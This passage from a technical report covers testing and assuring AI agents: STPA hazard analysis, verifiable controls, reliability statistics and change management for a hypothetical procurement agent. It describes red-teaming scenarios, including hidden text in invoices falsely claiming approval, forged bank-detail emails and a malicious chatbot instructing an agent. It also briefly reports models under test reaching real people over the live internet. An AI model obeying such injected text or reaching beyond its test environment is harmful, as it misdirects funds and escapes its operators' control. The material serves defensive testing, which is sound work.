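Some lists attach a control to each risk. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), for example, pairs cascading errors among agents with checks on the format of their messages and automatic cut-offs. Such a list brings in other people's experience, but an operator cannot learn from it that its own duplicate check compares the wrong numbers. Qi, Li and colleagues describe the risks in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), as illustrative rather than exhaustive. Lists are most useful as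 prompts for an analyst writing scenarios.

### Studies of STPA on AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most concrete example. It uses an adapted form of STPA to analyse a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In one scenario without an attacker, the agent moves a meeting to make room for a user's medical appointment and reveals the reason to colleagues. Each tool works as intended, and the harm comes from combining them.

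To prevent the loss of privacy, the researchers derived a rule that no email may contain event details private to people other than its recipient. They then used software to search a formal model of the agent for violations. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The search covered only sequences of limited length in the model, and the researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

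Other studies examined larger systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an agent doing research inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) developed prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI and tried them on agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency. That paper covers a simple control loop and does not fully address systems with several agents, such as the one in the procurement scenario.

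*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 workshop paper, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at an AI laboratory. The three methods gave complementary findings, including that a correct command can be useless if monitoring or intervention comes too late. AISI's July incident illustrates the danger, since its team noticed the incident late, though they contained it quickly.

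These studies show that STPA can produce specific and plausible requirements for agents, but not that operators who use it have fewer incidents. Showing that would require comparing similar deployments with and without STPA.

Evidence on how much work the analysis takes comes mainly from conventional software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google estimated that doing the same analysis at the outset would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. A light analysis of a cloud outage takes perhaps two hours, according to the blog Entropic Thoughts. An operator can also start with the most serious losses, as Mylius suggests. For the procurement agent, that would mean analysing "approve payment" before less important commands.

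AI can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that requires a model to address every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, or explain why a combination does not apply. They ran it with models from five vendors, and it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The researchers warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist or write constraints too vague to test, so a person still has to review the results.

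No published study seems to have compared the results of separate analysts applying STPA to the same AI agent. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) gives a reason to expect differences: analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, and the rest of the analysis depends on those structures. Agreement is also hard to measure. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement when models merely used different names for the same controller. An operator can reduce the problem with little effort by having two people draw the control structure separately and discuss the differences.

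### Agents that choose their own actions

STPA does not require a list of everything an agent might do, so analysts can use it even if nobody can write such a list in advance. Google says its engineers define the unsafe states of a system instead of trying to think of every action that could cause an outage. The procurement agent could arrive at a wrong payment in countless ways, but if money can leave only through the payment system, the analyst has just a few commands to examine.

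This answer depends on the agent having no other way to do the same thing. An agent with a web browser and an employee's bank login could make a transfer without using the payment system. For an agent that can run any code, "run code" is a single command with almost unlimited effects, so the four questions help little. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. The objection is largely right about general-purpose agents, and it gives operators a reason to remove unnecessary tools before starting the analysis.

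An agent can also cause harm through commands it is allowed to give. The procurement agent has to email suppliers, and one of those emails could reveal a competitor's prices. A payment system can check an account number against a record, but software is less reliable at judging the contents of a free-form email. The operator may therefore have to block the agent's access to competitors' prices while it writes to a supplier.

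Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe use of a command fits one of them. An analyst can still miss cases. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that an analysis is valid only within the boundary its analysts draw, and that a more detailed analysis is more likely to be mistaken for proof of safety. In the joint guidance's scenario, other agents came to rely on the procurement agent only after launch, so an analysis done at launch would have missed them. The operator needs to revisit the control structure whenever someone connects a new tool or another agent.

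## Verifying controls before an agent is released

The analysis of the procurement agent produced a list of constraints, such as a ban on paying the same invoice twice. Developers still have to build these constraints into the payment system, and someone has to check that they work there before the agent handles real money.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Verifying a control means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that the specification meets the real need. A tester can verify a payment system's rule against duplicates by submitting the same invoice twice and confirming that the system rejects the second copy. But the rule compares invoice numbers, and some suppliers reissue an unpaid invoice under a new number, so the organisation could still pay both versions. Repeating the test would never reveal this problem, so someone has to ask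 the accounts staff how suppliers behave.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to establish assurance so that they can maintain confidence in their agents. The stated use matters because evidence that an agent can safely pay domestic office suppliers is weak evidence that it can safely pay new contractors abroad.

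A control can be documented without working. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of a policy that limits an agent to reading data while the agent's credential also lets it write. Their working draft proposes a standard record for each agent, with three levels of evidence. For an "asserted" record, the institution compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. For a "validated" record, the institution tests the agent in its own environment, and for a "verified" record, an independent assessor runs the tests. These definitions differ from the usual engineering ones, so a buyer who reads that a vendor's agent is "validated" should ask who ran the tests and what they covered.

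### The form of a verifiable control

Staff can verify a control only if they know what would count as failure. A usable record has six parts:

- **Claim:** what the control does, and under which conditions.
- **Test:** what someone does to try to prove the claim false.
- **Pass mark:** the result required, fixed before the test.
- **Evidence:** the output of the test, with the versions and settings in force.
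- **Owner:** a named person who answers for the control.
- **Lapse:** the changes, or the date, after which the evidence no longer counts.

Hsu and colleagues include all of these in some form. They call the pass marks "floors", and a single failed floor blocks the record even if the agent's average performance is high. This rule is sensible for payments, because an agent that processes 99% of invoices correctly may still be able to empty an account. They also label each entry as measured, read from the settings, taken from a document or simply attested to by someone, so a reader can see which controls rest on a person's word.

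### Checking the design

Little can be run at the design stage, so most checks are inspections. The team can check each constraint to confirm that it doesn't rely only on the agent's instructions. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends placing a gateway between the model and its tools. The gateway checks the format of each request, the agent's authority and any preconditions before carrying out the action. A reviewer can confirm from the design diagrams that every route to the bank passes through the gateway.

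Permissions are easiest to correct at this stage. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are, from reading data to moving funds and creating further agents. They ask for explicit lists of permitted and prohibited classes. For the procurement agent, the prohibited list would include editing bank details and granting access to other agents. Testers later attempt each prohibited action, and every attempt must fail.

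Teams can also simulate a design before building it, as Doshi and colleagues did when they searched a model of their calendar agent for sequences that leaked private information. A search that finds no violations shows that the design satisfies the rules, provided that developers build what the model describes.

### What developers can prove and what they can only sample

Once an agent's components are built, developers can verify the ordinary software differently from the language model. A payment rule, for example, takes a few inputs, such as an amount, a date and an approval, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. If the rule is short, developers can use formal verification, a mathematical check that covers every possible input. More often, they read the code and test the values on either side of each limit. A proof covers only the code and its specification, so a correct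 rule can still release a payment that should have been held if somebody enters the wrong date in the supplier's record.

Nobody can check a language model this way, because its input can be any text and its output can vary even when the input does not. Setting the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero does not remove all the variation, because small rounding differences and server load can still change the result. Developers can therefore only sample the model's behaviour and estimate how often a given behaviour occurs.

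| Claim about the procurement agent | How to check it | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects a second payment for one invoice | Code inspection, boundary tests, possibly formal proof | The rule holds for every request that goes through the system |
| The agent cannot edit bank details | Inspect its permissions, then attempt an edit with its credential | This credential cannot make the edit by the routes tested |
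| A failed connection does not cause a double payment | Fault injection: cut the connection during a payment | The system recovers from the faults injected |
| The agent refers ambiguous invoices to a person | Repeated runs on varied invoices | An estimated rate for similar invoices |
| The agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices | Red teaming | These attackers did not succeed with the time and methods they had |
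| Staff can stop the agent | A timed rehearsal | They could stop it under the rehearsed conditions |

Testers should try forbidden actions both with and without the model. If they ask the agent to pay an unapproved account and it declines, the test shows how the model behaved but leaves the payment system untested, because no request reached it. A short script can test the payment system's control by using the agent's credential to send it the forbidden request directly. This also imitates an attacker who has taken over the agent's access.

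Fault injection means causing a breakdown on purpose. Suppose an agent orders a transfer and the bank carries it out, but the confirmation never arrives. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. Developers can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique number attached to a request so that the receiving system carries it out only once. To test the key, they cut the connection just after the bank receives the order, then check that the bank made only one transfer.

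To test the model, Hsu and colleagues want testers to mix routine work with cases at the edge of the agent's authority, conflicting instructions, outdated data and attempts to provoke prohibited actions. IMDA describes such tests by Google and the Singapore government on agents that operate a browser like a person. In one, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and, in a significant number of cases, included unneeded personal details. The logs of its reasoning showed that it sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it received. In another, testers used a malicious chatbot to give harmful instructions to an agent, which sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses. The testers could then propose specific remedies, such as a list of permitted websites.

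The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular red teaming, which is most informative when the attackers succeed. The public red-teaming contest showed that persistence matters, so a small team's failure to break in within two days is little evidence that the controls work.

### Testing whole sequences

Suppose the procurement agent can register a supplier, match an invoice to an order and approve a payment. Developers test each tool and find no fault. An attacker sends a forged invoice from "Northern Paper Ltd", a name almost identical to an existing supplier's. The agent finds no exact match, registers the company as new, matches the invoice to the existing supplier's order and approves the payment. A rule about changed bank details does not apply, because the new supplier's bank details have never changed.

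In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that testers must examine the agent's trajectory, the full series of its states and actions. Tests of individual tool calls can miss calls in the wrong order, unsafe intermediate states and failed attempts to recover. Like failure mode analysis, conventional testing assumes that parts behave the same together as they do alone. It also needs exact requirements, and developers cannot state a goal such as "escalate appropriately" exactly.

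A sequence test should check certain conditions after every step, as well as the final result. For instance, it could check that approved payments to a supplier never exceed the amount owed on its invoices. An agent might pay a supplier twice, notice the mistake and recover one payment. A test that checked only the final balance would miss that the organisation had lost control of the money for a time.

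No team can test every sequence of actions. Ten possible actions give a million sequences of six steps, even without counting the different texts an agent might read. The scenarios from the hazard analysis are a good place to start because each describes a path to a loss. Component tests remain useful because they take few resources and locate faults precisely. Mirto and colleagues still recommend them for stable software and for the connections between parts.

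The review's case for sequence testing rests more on how agents work than on measured failures in business. The review mapped 262 papers to see what researchers study. It did not grade the papers' quality, and one person did the screening. Two thirds of the papers used simulated environments and about a fifth used real ones. The review acknowledges that evidence about the trajectories of deployed agents is scarce.

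### Success over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it the next time. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and k = 8, this is about 43%.

This calculation is right for repeats of one task, or for eight tasks drawn independently from the same mix. It can mislead when people use an average success rate across tasks to estimate repeated success on the same task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that tasks differ in difficulty, so testers should calculate the chance of repeated success for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 90%, but the average chance of eight successes on the same task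 is 58%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, that chance is 90%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at customer service tasks in a simulated shop. When it attempted each task eight times, it succeeded every time on 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have done so on only about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. An operator can then give the agent the tasks it does dependably and keep the others for people.

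Estimating the figure from a small number of runs introduces another error. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of a task, raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but this estimate tends to be too high. The unbiased method is to calculate what share of all possible groups of eight among those 20 runs contain no failure:

C(18, 8) / C(20, 8) = 43,758 / 125,970 ≈ 35%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

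More runs of the same invoices also cannot replace more kinds of invoice. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate, for M tasks with N runs each, as:

(τ² + q/N) / M

In this formula, τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q/N is the average variance due to chance within a task. Increasing N reduces only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, overstating the precision. A tester who runs the same ten familiar invoices a thousand times learns little about how the agent handles other invoices. Even a perfect record does not prove that the true success rate is 100%, and it is harder still to determine how many tests would be enough.

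Averages can hide setbacks too. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of these drops may be due to chance, but an operator should still check the results for each important kind of task before accepting a better average.

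### Studies of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

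Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The robustness results were less intuitive. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. The procurement agent may therefore pass a test worded by its developer but fail when a manager words the same request differently, so testers should write each request in several ways, as different employees would.

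Predictability means that an agent's confidence helps predict whether it will succeed. Recent models were better calibrated, so they succeeded on closer to 80% of the tasks they rated at 80% confidence. Their ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. An operator that plans to have people check only the payments an agent is unsure about should first test, on its own invoices, how well the agent can tell its successes from its failures.

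The newest models also broke fewer of the rules set for τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

An agent can be consistent and still be wrong, as when a procurement agent always pays the wrong one of two similar suppliers. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1, the maximum. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), an analysis of 8,000 runs, found that agents that repeated the same steps were right more often, but that agents could also repeat a wrong answer with confidence.

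These studies give good reasons for repeated and varied tests, but a particular business cannot use them to determine its own failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues used one set-up per benchmark, left out deliberate attacks and relied on a language model to judge violations. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have since been succeeded. Tests can also contain mistakes. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which the agents' accuracy was considerably higher. An operator that writes its own tests should have an experienced accounts clerk check the expected answers.

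### Deciding to deploy

A developer's results may not hold on an operator's systems. Hsu and colleagues tie their record to one deployment, including its model, tools, credentials, settings and surroundings, because the same product is far riskier with access to live systems than with read-only access in a test environment. Before release, the operator should therefore list what the agent's actual credential allows, compare that list with the approved permissions, and attempt the forbidden actions again.

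IMDA describes how a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, tested access to data at City Developments Limited, a property company. The company's internal agent answers staff questions and should give each employee only the information they are authorised to see. The testers used seven accounts and covered four subject areas. They logged in with restricted accounts, asked indirectly about forbidden subjects over several messages, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them. A list of permissions alone would not have revealed such leaks.

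IMDA wants test environments to resemble real ones as closely as possible, but warns against giving agents access to real systems too early. In the AISI incident in July, for example, models under test reached real people through the live internet. Developers can first test a procurement agent with copies of real invoices and a simulated bank that accepts payment orders without moving money. They can then connect it to live records in read-only mode and compare the payments it would have made with those staff made.

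The operator should also rehearse stopping the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency lists kill switches and rollback under decommissioning, but operators may need them on the agent's first day of operation. At 10,000 payments a month, spread over 22 working days of eight hours, the agent makes nearly one payment a minute. If staff take ten minutes to stop it, about nine more payments will go out, worth roughly $14,000 in total. A rehearsal should measure the time from the order to stop until the last payment leaves, confirm that the agent's credentials no longer work, and establish what happened to each payment in progress. Staff should then restart the agent and check that it does not send any payment twice.

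The person who decides on release needs results for each important control rather than a single score. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring how an agent works, including how often it breaks a constraint, as well as its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production. If a control misses its pass mark, the operator can fix it, remove the tool it was meant to guard, or postpone the release.

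### One control in full

Suppose the procurement agent's operator guards against forged changes of bank details by requiring approval for any payment to a vendor whose details changed within the past seven days. This rule is a second barrier in case an employee wrongly confirms a fraudulent account.

The sentence is too vague to test as it stands. It leaves open whether a new vendor counts as changed, whether the seven days run to the agent's decision or to the moment the money leaves, and who can approve. The operator settles these points in the record:

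| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a payment is due to leave, the payment system holds it if the vendor's bank details are less than 168 hours old, unless an authorised employee has approved that payment to that account |
| Test | Ten scripted requests to the payment system, then 20 fraud scenarios with the complete agent, run ten times each |
| Pass mark | The expected result in all ten scripted cases, and no unapproved payment within the seven days in any of the 200 runs |
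| Evidence | Test output, software versions, settings and the payment system's own log |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable |
| Lapse | A change to the payment system, vendor records, approval process or agent's access, or 90 days |

The scripted requests examine the edges of the rule and some ways around it:

| Case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Details changed one minute less than seven days ago, no approval | Hold |
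| Details changed one minute more than seven days ago, no approval | Pay |
| Details changed two days ago, valid approval | Pay |
| Another payment that reuses the same approval | Hold |
| Approval given before the details changed | Hold |
| Payment scheduled last week, details changed yesterday | Hold |
| Details changed eight days ago and again yesterday | Hold |
| Vendor record created yesterday | Hold |
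| History of changes unavailable | Hold |
| The agent's own credential submits the approval | Refuse |

The two cases that end in payment are necessary, because a broken system that held everything would pass all the other tests.

Next, the testers run the complete agent. In some scenarios, a forged email announces a new account and demands urgent payment. In others, hidden text in an invoice falsely states that the finance manager has already approved it. Suppose the agent requests a forbidden payment in 14 of the 200 runs and the payment system holds all 14. The control has passed, and the operator has also learned that the attacks misled the model in 7% of the runs. If the agent had requested no forbidden payments, only the scripted requests would have tested whether the payment system can hold one.

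Validation may still lead the operator to change the rule. A fraudster who knows about the seven days can change the details, wait until the eighth day and then send an invoice. The genuine supplier may not notice anything until its own invoice is overdue, perhaps a month later. By then the money would be gone, even though the rule had passed every test. A better rule would also require approval for the first payment to any new account, however long ago the details changed. The operator should also check the workload. If 50 payments a month need approval and each takes ten minutes, staff will spend a little over eight hours a month on them.

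### The risk of paperwork

Checks at every stage can become forms that people complete because a release requires them. Hsu and colleagues observe that some control catalogues for the financial sector cover whether controls exist but not the settings of running systems. They add that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, shows that an organisation has a sound management system but does not show how any particular agent behaves. They are promoting an alternative, but the gap they describe is real. The lowest level of their alternative has the same weakness, since it shows only what an institution believes it has deployed. It is useful as a low-effort inventory of agents, but it does not justify releasing one.

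Planting a fault is a simple way to find out whether a check has become a formality. For example, an engineer could switch off the seven-day rule in the test environment without telling the testers. If the next report still shows a pass, the testers are copying old results or their test does not work. The exercise takes perhaps an hour and provides better evidence than another signature.

Once someone has written the ten scripted requests, a computer can run them in minutes and save the output, so staff have no reason to fill in the result by hand. Their time is better spent deciding which failures matter and reading the logs of unexpected ones.

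These measures do not prevent an organisation from choosing easy tests. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and can use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. An independent assessor reduces this risk but adds cost, so it makes most sense for agents that can move money or change access. For the procurement agent, a colleague from internal audit could choose some of the scenarios and keep them from the developers until the test. For a calendar assistant that can only read one employee's own meetings, it may be enough to confirm that its credential gives no access to anyone else's meetings.

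## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The test record for the seven-day rule on bank details expires after 90 days, or sooner if something it depends on changes. An expiry date alone would not be enough, because such a change could come before that date. Suppose the procurement agent depends on twelve things that other people can change, such as the model, the accounting software and the supplier database, and each has a 5% chance of changing in any month. If the changes are independent, the chance that none of them changes in three months is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%.

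### How approval expires

Vendors replace models, and a new one might refer fewer ambiguous invoices to staff even if it performs better on average. One of the operator's managers adds an instruction to pay small suppliers promptly, and the agent starts approving invoices it would previously have queried. An update to the accounting software adds tax to the "amount due" field, and the agent overpays because it still adds tax itself.

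Memory can change an agent's behaviour without anyone editing the agent. If the agent has noted that a supplier bills in two instalments, it may later mistake a duplicate invoice for the second instalment. Permissions tend to grow because staff quickly notice when an agent lacks access it needs, but seldom notice when it has too much. Someone may let the agent read contracts for a year-end audit and forget to remove the access.

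An agent's role can also change while the agent itself stays the same, because other agents come to rely on its outputs. For instance, a stock-planning agent might start treating every approved invoice as proof that the goods have arrived. A wrong approval would then also distort the next order, an effect the original tests did not cover.

Researchers have paid little attention to whether evidence about agents stays valid over time. Of the 262 papers in the review by Mirto and colleagues, only 14 deal mainly with this question, while 105 deal mainly with how agents behave.

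### When a changed agent needs new tests

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a system assessed again as if it were new after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. A change of operating system can qualify, according to *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act.

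In practice, it is hard to tell which changes count as substantial modifications. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, and adds new data and video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, whether that counts depends on which changes were anticipated in the original assessment. Even lowering the cut-off score in the vendor's settings can change the risk without any change to the code.

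This test also works poorly when systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates. The second bases its alarm threshold on the first's risk rating. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also shifts its ratings, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

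Asking which evidence a change affects is more useful to an operator than asking whether the agent is still "the same". CERRE notes that EU product guidance does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. If the vendor replaces the procurement agent's model, the ten scripted requests to the payment system remain good evidence, because the payment system has not changed. But the finding that attacks misled the model in 7% of runs applies only to the old model. An operator that puts its controls outside the model therefore has less to retest when the vendor replaces the model.

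### Continuous assurance

In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) describe an agent that legal staff at a major aerospace company built without engineers. When the agent began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how the company would detect that it had stopped working correctly and who would be alerted, but nobody could answer.

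Levy and Berger propose repeated checks that an agent is still fit for use. They do not try to prove that its every answer is correct. Their process has five parts, which could apply to the procurement agent as follows:

1. The operator draws up a dependency map of everything the agent needs and everything that uses its outputs. The map includes the model, instructions, supplier records, bank connection, credentials and the stock-planning agent.
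2. The operator writes a readiness contract, which sets the minimum conditions for using the agent. For instance, the price list must be less than a day old, a test request to each tool must return the expected fields, and the agent must refer a known ambiguous invoice to a person.
3. Software checks these conditions on a schedule, and again whenever something on the map changes.
4. If a check fails, a diagnosis places the fault in one of nine classes, such as permissions, retrieval of information or output format, and estimates its effect.
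5. A named owner receives the result and a suggested repair. If the agent does important work, an administrator also receives it and may restrict the agent until it passes.

The contract also requires the agent to have an owner. If the owner has left the company and nobody has taken over, the agent fails the contract even when it passes every technical check.

Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a custom version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios they wrote, including a missing source document, a tool error and an agent with no owner. They recorded the expected finding for each scenario in advance, and the auditor's conclusions matched all six. In two scenarios, it correctly reported that it lacked the evidence to decide.

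The experiment shows that the method can produce practical checks, but not how many real failures those checks would catch. Levy and Berger chose both the scenarios and the right answers, and they did not measure missed faults, false alarms or recovery time. They also point out that an auditor based on a language model can degrade in the same ways as the agents it examines. Operators can avoid much of this problem by using ordinary software to check simple conditions, such as whether a credential works or a price list is current.

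More frequent checks find faults sooner but take more resources. Suppose the procurement agent loses access to current prices and overpays by $500 a day until a check reveals the fault. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it lasts on average for half the interval between checks:

| Interval between checks | Average time before detection | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | $7,500 |
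| 7 days | 3.5 days | $1,750 |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | $250 |

A daily check is clearly worthwhile if software can do it in seconds, but harder to justify if it takes an employee two hours. False alarms also matter, because ten daily checks that each give a false alarm 2% of the time would produce about six a month, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Operators can save time by deciding how to handle expected changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for this. Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI can include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to market a device. The plan covers the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Federal Register, 2024). The FDA reviews the plan with the application,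 and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and specify the accuracy each new version must reach. If the maker later wanted the software to detect a different disease, the plan would not cover that change.

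Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans, according to a JAMA Health Forum study reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none that use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plans are therefore largely untried on systems as open-ended as agents.

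Operators of agents can still adopt the basic method of naming likely changes and fixing the tests for each. But most will have no regulator to review the plan, and a device manufacturer controls its own software, while an agent's operator often depends on a vendor's schedule. A plan for the procurement agent could look like this:

| Change | Evidence it affects | Before the change goes live |
|---|---|---|
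| New model version | All estimates of the model's behaviour | Repeat the 200 fraud runs and the tests on ambiguous invoices |
| New instructions | The model's behaviour on related tasks | Test those tasks with several wordings of each request |
| New tool or wider access | The hazard analysis, permission tests and sequence tests | Redraw the control structure, attempt the forbidden actions and repeat the sequence tests |
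| Payment system update | Tests of the payment rules | Repeat the scripted requests |
| Another agent begins to use the outputs | The analysis of possible losses | Work out what a wrong output would cause that agent to do |
| Any other change | Unknown | Hold the change until the owner decides what to test |

The operator should compare each new version with the first approved version as well as with its predecessor. An agent that loses one percentage point of accuracy in each of ten updates could seem acceptable every time and end up ten points worse. The plan should also keep the original pass marks, because a team eager to install a new model may be tempted to lower them.

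### Security fixes that cannot wait

If an operator retests an agent before installing an update, any security flaw that the update repairs stays open during the test. Suppose an attacker could use a flaw to divert $60,000, with a 0.5% chance of an attack each day. A full retest takes five days, so waiting has an expected cost of about 5 × 0.005 × $60,000 = $1,500. If the update has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 fault that the retest would have caught, installing it immediately has an expected cost of $500, so the operator should do that. If the chance of a fault were 20%, the expected cost would be $2,000, and waiting would be better.

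Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and the danger can rise quickly after a vendor publishes a fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. A sensible compromise is to run the ten scripted requests, which take minutes, and then install the fix. The operator can lower the agent's daily payment cap until the longer tests of the model are complete. Suspending the agent would be safer, but staff would then spend about 114 hours on its payments over five working days, at three minutes a payment.

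Vendors can make the choice easier by releasing security fixes separately from new models. The operator could then install a fix without invalidating its evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Changes made by suppliers

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model or tool instead of the newest one. This gives the operator time to test a replacement. However, the vendor may still change the software around a pinned model, and may eventually withdraw the old version. Pinning can also leave the operator without security fixes.

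Operators should therefore ask vendors for a contract clause that requires notice of changes. A reasonable clause might require 30 days' notice of a new model, with access to both the old and new versions during that time. For urgent security fixes, the vendor could give notice when it releases them. A small customer may not be able to get these terms, but it can run the same few test invoices every day and look for sudden changes in the results.

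The operator also needs an inventory of components, so that if someone discovers a flaw in one, the operator can find out which agents use it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a registry of third-party components and refer buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list a program's components. The agencies also recommend allowing only approved versions of tools and regularly comparing the registry of agents with those actually running. An inventory made at purchase is not enough, because some agents and tools load new software while they run.

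Other companies' agents are harder to track. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses A2A, a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. An agent using A2A advertises its capabilities but does not have to reveal its plans, tools or instructions, so a supplier could replace its invoicing agent without the customer noticing. The procurement agent's operator should therefore check the invoicing agent's messages as it would check emails from outside the company.

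### Retiring an agent

The Digital Transformation Agency warns that retiring an AI system late or insecurely can leave access in place and lead to unintended activity. Its *Statement 40* requires an agency's retirement plan to list which parts will be shut down or reused, assess the effects on the agency's work, and provide for telling people about the closure in advance.

For the procurement agent, staff could take these steps:

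1. Find everything that uses the agent's outputs and arrange a replacement.
2. Stop the schedules and triggers that start new work, including any recurring payments the agent has set up.
3. Complete, cancel or hand over each payment in progress.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials in every system, including the bank, email and supplier portals.
5. Try the old credentials and confirm that every system rejects them.
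6. Archive the logs, then delete or transfer the agent's memory.

In an emergency, staff should revoke the credentials first, even if they then have to sort out unfinished payments by hand. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire automatically, which provide some protection if staff fail to revoke one.

An agent's memory and logs need different treatment. The organisation may need the logs a year later if a supplier disputes a payment. The memory may contain confidential prices or false information that an attacker planted, and copying it to a new agent would transfer these too. Staff should pass on only the information they have checked.

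### Which duties are binding

Few laws specifically require an ordinary business to retest or retire its agents in these ways. The joint guidance is advisory, and the Australian standard applies to government agencies. General laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to work an organisation gives to an agent.

The EU's AI Act will impose duties on providers and operators of high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

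Systems on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to delay redesigning older systems, even when a new design would be safer.

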